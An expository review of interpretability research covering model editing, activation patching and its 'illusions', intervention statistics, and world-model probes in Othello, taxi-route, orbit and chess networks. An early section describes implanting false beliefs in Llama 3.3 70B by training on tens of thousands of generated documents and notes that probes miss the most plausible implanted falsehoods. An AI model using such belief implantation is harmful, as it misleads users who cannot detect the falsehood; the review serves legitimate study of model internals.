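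Liu and colleagues go further than their own results support when they conclude that the success of model editing is largely illusory and that edits link a name to a word without using the rest of the sentence. On another dataset, WCF, the Llama model gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones, so it did respond to the word "not". Small models may also handle negation badly without any editing. Still, the usual tests clearly overstate what the edits achieve. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that evaluators often feed the model the correct earlier words of an answer while scoring the later ones, which also inflates the results. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, every editing method did worse.

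Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this kind of editing with training a model on documents that present a falsehood as true. They chose 24 false claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. For the editing, they used AlphaEdit, a recent method, to insert the same material one sentence at a time.

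AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim without changing related answers. The model trained on documents used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept to the claim through four turns of counterarguments from a second model. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were less durable. Researchers designed AlphaEdit for single facts rather than detailed stories, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it, but the documents clearly produced a more coherent false belief.

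Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements inside a smaller model. It caught most of the falsehoods, but failed on all those about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods, so users would be least likely to question them.

### From the stored association to Seattle

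ROME gives good evidence that the model's answer depends on associations in its weights. But the same kind of edit would work just as well on a false association, so changing the model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" provides almost no evidence about whether "Seattle" was true.

Meng and colleagues took the correct answers from a source outside the model, the public database Wikidata. They used these facts to score edits and to select prompts, tracing only those that the model got right, but they never varied the facts themselves.

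Examining the weights might at least reveal tampering. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern that can help identify the edited layer and the kind of fact involved. Such a pattern would be a reason to check the answer. But a model learns a falsehood from a careless article by the same process that it learns facts, so there is no reason to expect a similar pattern in that case.

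The location of Orvane, the furniture company that moved from Lyon to Lille, affects a model's answer in three steps: the location affects what people write, their texts affect the weights, and the weights affect the answer. Editing tests the third step. Slocum and colleagues provide evidence for the second, because they changed the documents and the model's answers changed to match. The first step happens outside the model, and checking it means asking whether the writers had good sources and would have written "Lille" if the company had moved earlier.

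A researcher could test all three steps together using a company register. She would pick companies that moved well before the training texts ended, and similar companies that did not move. If the model gives the new city for most of the first group and the old city for the second, its answers tracked head offices up to that time. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals. Tracing could still help her decide whether the result applies to Orvane, if it indicated that the model recalls Orvane's city the same way it recalls those of the companies she checked. She would need a tracing method whose results did not change with the wording of the prompt or the kind of corruption. She would also need to know that Orvane had not moved since.

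## Patches that create states the model never enters

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit might work in an unexpected layer by opening a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed how this can happen and found that activation patching can also open dormant pathways. The patched model then gives the expected answer through a pathway it does not use on ordinary text.

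### Patching along one direction

The simplest patches replace the whole output of a head or layer. Researchers often want something finer, because one activation can carry several kinds of information and no single neuron need correspond to any of them. A common hypothesis is that each kind of information lies along its own direction in activation space. To patch along a direction *v* (a vector of length 1), a researcher changes only how far the activation extends along *v*:

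patched A = A + (*v*·B − *v*·A) *v*,

where A is the activation in the run she is patching and B is the activation from the other run. Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was in A.

She can find *v* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction step by step until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and later layers use only *y*. The value of *x* differs between inputs, but *y* is 0 on every ordinary input. Input A gives (−1, 0) and input B gives (1, 0). The network answers A and B differently because of information that bypasses this layer, but if *y* were 1, it would give B's answer to A.

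| Patch from B into A | Resulting activation | Answer to A |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Along *x* only | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Along *y* only | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Switches to B's answer |

In the last row, *v*·A is −1/√2 and *v*·B is 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The difference in *x* moves *y* to a value it never normally takes. A researcher who saw only this row would wrongly conclude that the network uses this layer to tell A from B.

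Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *x* causally disconnected, because no change along it affects the output. They call a direction like *y* dormant, because swapping its values between ordinary inputs has almost no effect on the output, although some other value would change it.

### A feed-forward layer with no part in the task

They looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, signal to the name mover heads whether the repeated name came first or second. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

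Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction inside that feed-forward layer and another in the stream of vectors just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". They measured how often the preference reversed and the average fall in the difference between the two names' logits, as a percentage of the original difference.

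| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

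Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", while patching one direction in it almost halved that preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of this effect, as in the two-coordinate example. The same removal barely reduced the effect of patching the direction in the stream.

Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream result separately by calculating which direction would most change the name movers' attention, without searching for one that produced the desired answer. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5% and reversed the model's preference in 45.1% of sentences.

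The shape of a feed-forward layer helps explain the result. In GPT-2 small, the layer expands the stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them back to 768, so the hidden activations can change in 2,304 independent directions without affecting the layer's output. Information about the order of the names enters the layer with the stream, and some of it ends up along these ignored directions. The output weights can also write any vector into the stream, so some direction in the hidden activations would produce the signal the name movers use, even if no ordinary sentence moves the activations that way. Adding this direction to an ignored one that carries the name order gives a direction that passes the patching test.

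In the longer 2023 version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that this can happen in feed-forward layers between two components that communicate. Researchers have found many circuits with this arrangement, so the effect is probably common, though the argument is informal. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so that direction was an artefact of the search.

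They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where signals from earlier components cannot bypass the patch, and checking more than a direction's effect on the answer.

### From a patch to an edit

Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. At the last token of the subject, they found directions in feed-forward layers where patching changed one answer to the other. The effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

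They then proved that every such patch has an equivalent rank-one edit. Suppose the layer's output weights *W* turn an activation *u* into *Wu*, and the patch changes this output by *a*. The edited weights

*W′* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, with *b*ᵀ*u* = 1,

give *W′u* = *Wu* + *a*, which is the same output as the patch gives.

In the two-coordinate example, the output weights are (0, 1), because only *y* matters. The patch raises the output for A from 0 to 1, so *a* = 1. The vector *b* = (−1, 0) satisfies the condition, since its product with A is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The edited weights are (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1), so the output for A = (−1, 0) is 1, and the output now depends on *x* as well as *y*.

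Unlike the patch, an edit of this kind applies to every token, but the researchers found negligible differences between the two in practice. This could explain the results of Hase and colleagues, since an edit can work by creating the connection it needs at a layer that never stored the fact. The proof does not show that all of ROME's edits work this way.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

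Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which accepts that patching along directions can also give faithful results.

One of their objections is that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. Their example is a network that copies a number. The number 1 produces the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and 5 produces (5, 0, 5). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so on ordinary inputs only the third neuron carries the number to the output. Several patches from the run on 5 give the right output, 5, in the run on 1.

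| Patch into the run on 1 | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works through the second neuron, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues would call this patch illusory and the one along (0, 0, 1) faithful. But (0, 0, 1) also has a part that doesn't affect the output. It is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject (0, 0, 1).

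That result depends on scaling. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale the vector, and they expect rescaling to increase the loss of the effect, but in their example it removes that loss.

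Their broader point is still sound. Some of the variation that inputs cause in activations will naturally have no effect on later layers, so a direction is not discredited just because it includes some of that variation.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. When they repeated the search, patching the feed-forward layer reversed the preference in about 4% of sentences, compared with 70% for the stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can be misleading. If a model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and "John" 0.495, a patch that lowered Mary's probability to 0.5025 would roughly halve the logit difference, but the model would behave almost exactly as before.

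This warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 started further from even odds. Its logit difference averaged about 3.3, which makes "Mary" 27 times as probable as "John". A 46.7% fall in that difference reduces the ratio to about 6, which is a substantial effect for one layer, even though "Mary" usually remains more probable.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply produce the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, and Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect seems strongest with little data. However, Makelov and colleagues had tested the direction for the order of names on sentences not used in training, so new test sentences alone do not remove the problem.

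The two sides largely agree about what happens inside the network. Wu and colleagues consider a dormant pathway a discovery about the network's structure, and say such effects are "simply facts about how networks work". Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathways the model uses on ordinary text. The experiment shows that changing a direction can change the answer, but it would be false to conclude that the model uses the feed-forward layer to choose between Mary and John. A person deciding whether to believe an answer from an unpatched model needs to know how that model produced it, so "illusion" is a reasonable word for this purpose.

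Used carefully, DAS can support earlier findings. Wu and colleagues searched for the order of the names in the combined outputs of layer 8's heads, leaving out one head at a time. Accuracy fell most when they left out head 8.6 or 8.10, both of which Wang and colleagues had identified by path patching. But patching a direction in head 8.6 alone never reversed the model's preference, and patching one in the two heads together reversed it less than 20% of the time. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the original circuit suggests.

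### Swapping coordinates leaves the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the range of activations that a model produces on ordinary inputs. The activation (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example lies outside it. So does (1, 0, 5) in the network that copies numbers, because the first and third neurons are always equal on ordinary inputs. In that network, however, the output does not depend on the first neuron, so the mismatch does not change the output.

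Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often interventions leave the natural distribution and when this matters. They begin with a proof for two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on zero. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), at a distance of

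√(*r*² + *r*²) = √2 *r* ≈ 1.41*r*

from the centre, which is outside the disc.

If activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of random swaps land outside it. If they all lie on its edge, like the two neurons in Mueller's example, almost every swap leaves the edge, and about half land outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that contains the results of all such swaps is a box with sides parallel to the axes. This is because repeated swaps can combine any value of one coordinate with any value of the others, and only a box contains every combination.

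They then measured three methods used on large language models. The first adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. They tested the first two on Llama 3 8B and the third on a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights.

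Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one group to make it match the other. In each case, the distance was larger than between two sets of natural activations. The methods had changed the model's behaviour as intended, so controlling a model successfully does not show that its activations stayed natural. Grant and colleagues stress that the distance alone does not invalidate any particular finding.

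### Harmless and pernicious departures

Some departures cannot affect the answer. If the next weights *W* turn a change *d* into zero, then

*W*(*h* + *d*) = *Wh* + *Wd* = *Wh*,

and everything computed from *Wh* stays the same. A change can also be harmless if a later layer uses only the sign of a number. Moving that number from 2 to 7 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output will be the same.

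Whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that cancels out in *Wh* does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could mislead someone studying a single weight's contribution.

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. They built a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A when the total is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B.

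| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both patched inputs as A. The patch works on the first kind of B only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, but it works on the second kind through a unit that some natural A inputs also activate. Someone who recorded only the network's decisions would count both patches as equally successful.

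One possible safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest point among the natural activations for A or between them. Grant and colleagues point out that unit 3 then stays inactive and the input no longer counts as A. But the nearest point is midway between the two kinds of A, and the network does not classify that point as A. The correction therefore cannot prevent this false success without also cancelling the patch that worked through unit 1, an ordinary unit.

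In a larger version of the network, the same patch causes different behaviour in different contexts. A separate context value normally has to exceed 1 before the network chooses a third class, C. After the patch on the first kind of B, a value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only at lower values would see it turn B into A and miss this change. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible. Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of contexts and reporting how far the activations have moved from the natural distribution.

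### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent departures by adding a penalty to DAS. Suppose a model represents shape and colour, and a patch is meant to turn a red circle into a red square. The researcher runs the model on real red squares and averages their activations to get a target *t*. For a patched activation *p*, the penalty is

½‖*p* − *t*‖² − ½cos(*p*, *t*),

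so it is lower when *p* is closer to *t* and points in a similar direction. The program minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual error in the model's answer.

With Boundless DAS on the Llama-based model, a small weight on the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The original dataset contained few examples with the required combinations of values, so the researchers had to generate more.

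They tested a modified penalty on an artificial task with ten classes, using it in place of the usual error.

| What DAS minimised | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the answer | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Penalty for unnatural activations | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The patches were almost equally accurate, although one set moved activations more than four times as far from the natural distribution. The difference would therefore have been hard to detect from accuracy. It mattered when the researchers trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. The penalty gave better results on the new classes, and the divergence measured in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

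This is good evidence that keeping patches close to natural activations can help a result carry over to new cases, at least in a simple artificial task. It is weaker evidence that the patches followed the model's ordinary pathways. Grant and colleagues note that a hidden pathway may still be active after the distance is reduced, and that the penalty also discourages harmless departures. The target is an average, and Mueller's circle shows that an average of natural activations may not be natural.

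### Learned alignments that fit any algorithm

Researchers also use DAS to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might first determine whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and then output the next name. The researcher changes the order inside the algorithm, makes the corresponding patch in the network and checks whether the algorithm and the network output the same name. The proportion of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy.

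This requires an alignment map, a reversible transformation separating the part of an activation that represents the order from the rest. DAS normally allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.

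These assumptions are fairly mild, and they suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then run the algorithm itself and select an activation that makes the network produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a neural network with up to eight layers as the flexible map. The map reached 100% accuracy on the names task in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which had not learned the task either.

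The 410-million-parameter model began to show an ability to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map became nearly perfect only by the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Running the same search on an untrained copy would therefore have cast doubt on the eight-layer map and supported the linear one.

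The choice of map also affected where in a network the algorithm seemed to be. A smaller network had learned to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear maps, the results of the comparisons were much harder to find in its third layer than in earlier ones, but there was no such difference with flexible maps.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm for the smaller network scored only about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their flexible map. But in the other experiments, flexible maps scored well on examples not used in training, so the problem can also arise in practice.

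The theorem does not apply if the map must be linear, but networks appear to store some information nonlinearly, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Linear maps can also mislead. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a layer with random weights was linear, and it worked because the rest of the model had learned to respond to the signal it produced.

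### Choosing tests after seeing the results

Researchers often look at their results after a few hundred patches, stop when the score seems good enough, or choose the next patches where they expect failures. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if they fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes a way to keep the statistics valid without fixing that number.

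The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. She then uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with, for example, 95% probability, however often she checks. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version after *n* tests has a margin of

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²),

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that permits only one look. A more efficient version, which narrows when the scores vary little, had a margin of about 0.005 in an experiment on GPT-2 small.

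A researcher who chooses tests based on earlier results can correct the average by weighting each result. Suppose that 10% of the patches covered by a claim are in late layers, where they succeed 50% of the time, and the other 90% succeed 90% of the time, so the true average is 86%. After noticing the failures, she makes 40% of her patches in late layers, and the raw average falls to 74%. If she multiplies each late-layer result by 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and each other result by 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, the average returns to 86%. She has to keep drawing some tests from the original mix so that no result gets an extreme weight.

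On the names task, restoring a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small recovered an average of 97.2% of the clean behaviour. The efficient method needed 102 tests to establish that recovery was above 90%, while the simple one needed 1,875. But in an experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, choosing tests adaptively doubled the number needed to confirm a high score. It was more useful for finding failures.

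The score also depended heavily on the interventions. One simplified version of the digit network kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. The simplified and original networks agreed 99.0% of the time when the researcher swapped each of these units between images with a probability of 10%, but only 68.9% of the time when the probability was 50%. A claim that an explanation is 99% faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the interventions.

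The recovery score is cut off at 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots counts as a perfect recovery. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defends this partly by arguing that extreme scores can come from unnatural activations. But that is a reason to report extreme scores separately, since they could show that a patch has left the natural distribution.

Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of how well a patch works, but it doesn't show whether the patch works through the pathway the model normally uses. If a patch reliably activates a dormant pathway, more tests will produce a very narrow confidence interval around its high score. Recovery also measures a return to the model's own answer on the unaltered prompt, whether or not that answer is correct, so a circuit could be certified at 95% recovery on questions the model always gets wrong.

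## Models trained on board games and maps, where the truth is known

To find out whether a model's activations match the facts, researchers need a world small enough for them to know all its facts. Several groups have therefore trained networks on board games, taxi routes and simulated planets, where they know in advance what a correct representation would contain.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

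In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the game of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data listed the squares played, such as E3 or C5, in order, but did not include the rules, the layout of the board or the colour of any disc.

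The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another network without the quarter of possible games that open at C5, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes trained to read each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. A probe with one more layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of squares on the untrained network, which is evidence that it wasn't simply working out the board for itself.

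To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there. They then worked out which moves would be legal on the changed board and compared them with the same number of the network's most probable moves. For example, if the legal moves are C4, D3 and F5 and the network's top three are C4, D3 and G6, there are two errors, because F5 is missing and G6 is illegal.

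| Changed board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could never occur in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

It is hard to believe that a dormant pathway produced these results, even though the impossible boards presumably required unnatural activations. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that gives the desired answer, whereas Li and colleagues edited activations only to change the probe's reading of one square. The rules of Othello determined which moves were correct, and the edit did not use those rules. A dormant pathway would have had to apply them correctly to boards that no game had ever produced.

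*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose the activation along some direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". When black is about to move, +1 means a black disc, but one move later it means a white one. A linear probe for "black" therefore finds no consistent pattern across a game. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

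This also made the edit simpler. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

But the network does not always depend on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler calculations may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and these simpler calculations.

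In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples and measures how far the activations shift between consecutive moves. It identifies illegal moves better than chance, which is a modest result.

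### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In the paper's version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns with 1,000 spaces each, and can use any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the discs.

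They looked for the same weakness in networks trained on taxi routes. The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new journeys, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

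Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, the directions possible from there do not depend on how the taxi arrived. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

They also forced the taxi to make detours by replacing some of the network's choices with random legal turns. Replacing 1% of them cut the shortest-routes network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walks network still gave valid routes 97% of the time with half its choices replaced and 74% with three quarters replaced. That 74% fell to 51% when the replacements were always the legal turns to which the network gave the lowest probability.

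Finally, the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walks network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and those routes produced a map much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network had an incoherent map.

### Losing one's place on a correct map

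Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about the random-walks network's map. They could read the taxi's location from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the other's. The network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the vectors of random intersections.

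They also tested the streets by adding an intersection's vector, supplying a move and checking which intersection's vector grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

The network can still mistake its location on this map. It has vectors for more than 4,500 intersections, but 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, interference can make the signal for a different one stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training. The routes used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in the training data.

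Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding the correct intersection's vector after every move.

| Test of the random-walks network | Without help | With the correct position added |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Same continuations after different routes | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Errors in tracking position explain some of the network's failures, but 28% of the detour journeys still failed when the correct position was supplied. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network is unreliable, but their conclusion that its internal map is incoherent does not follow. A map drawn from a network's outputs cannot show whether the internal map is wrong or is correct but used at the wrong position.

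Their conclusion still holds for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on altered distances. Vafa and colleagues' probes were right more than 90% of the time in both networks, but that figure is an average over all moves, so busy streets can dominate it. Changing the position that the network represented also worked reliably for only 15% and 17% of intersections, compared with 94% in the network trained on random walks. Someone who judged the networks by the quality of their ordinary routes might well have preferred one without a usable map.

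Training data seem to account for much of the difference, because expert games and shortest routes leave out most of what the rules allow. Othello-GPT shows the same pattern. The version trained on random games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests and handled detours, while a version trained on championship games failed.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse. Newton later explained it by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn the forces from the orbits. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

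The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable form should have learned this from a few examples, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the network's outputs for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

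This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could easily reuse. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned nothing general about orbits, because predicting an ellipse does not require calculating a force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified two likely reasons for the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its token embeddings gave only a rough map of space (*R*² = 0.86), so it could not calculate distances reliably. It also received a long series of past positions, which allowed it to fit curves.

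Newton's method needs only the last two positions. For a short time step Δ*t* and a sun of mass *M* at the origin,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − *GM*(Δ*t*)² × current / *r*³,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and each position is a pair of coordinates. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a simplified version of the problem, using continuous coordinates and varying how many positions each network could use.

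| Positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different true description. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that either kind of network calculates its predictions from these quantities. Giving the simulated planet a sudden push could test this. A network that fits an ellipse to all the past positions should keep making errors because it still includes positions from the old orbit, while one that calculates forces should predict accurately again after two new positions.

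### Editing one fact and checking what follows

Suppose a network trained on taxi routes has learned a separate rule for each familiar stretch of road, such as "after N, N, E from the station, N is legal". A probe may still read the taxi's location, because the moves that trigger a rule also determine where the taxi is. But changing the represented location would not alter all the rules together. If the network uses a map, the same edit should change its predictions of the legal turns, the direction of the destination and the next place the taxi reaches, all to fit the new location.

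The most informative experiment is therefore to edit one represented fact and compare as many of its consequences as possible with the true ones, preferably in situations missing from the training data. The Othello edits do this well because one disc can affect whether several moves are legal. Moving the taxi tests only one turn, though the experiment on streets adds a further step. Detours are also needed to test whether the network can keep its representation correct on an unfamiliar route.

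A chess experiment shows that being able to read the board from a network's activations is not enough to trust its moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks, and those trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. They then played the networks against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game. One trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, with a failure rate of 39%, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

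In another attack, the program chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. For networks trained on the largest datasets, more than 80% of the illegal moves this attack provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe read. The activations therefore contained the information needed to reject those moves, but the networks made them anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the readable board has no causal role in most of these networks. However, their evidence comes from the last layer, and they did not edit the board in the activations. A network could use the board in its middle layers and have little need for it by the last, so edits like those on Othello-GPT might give a different result.

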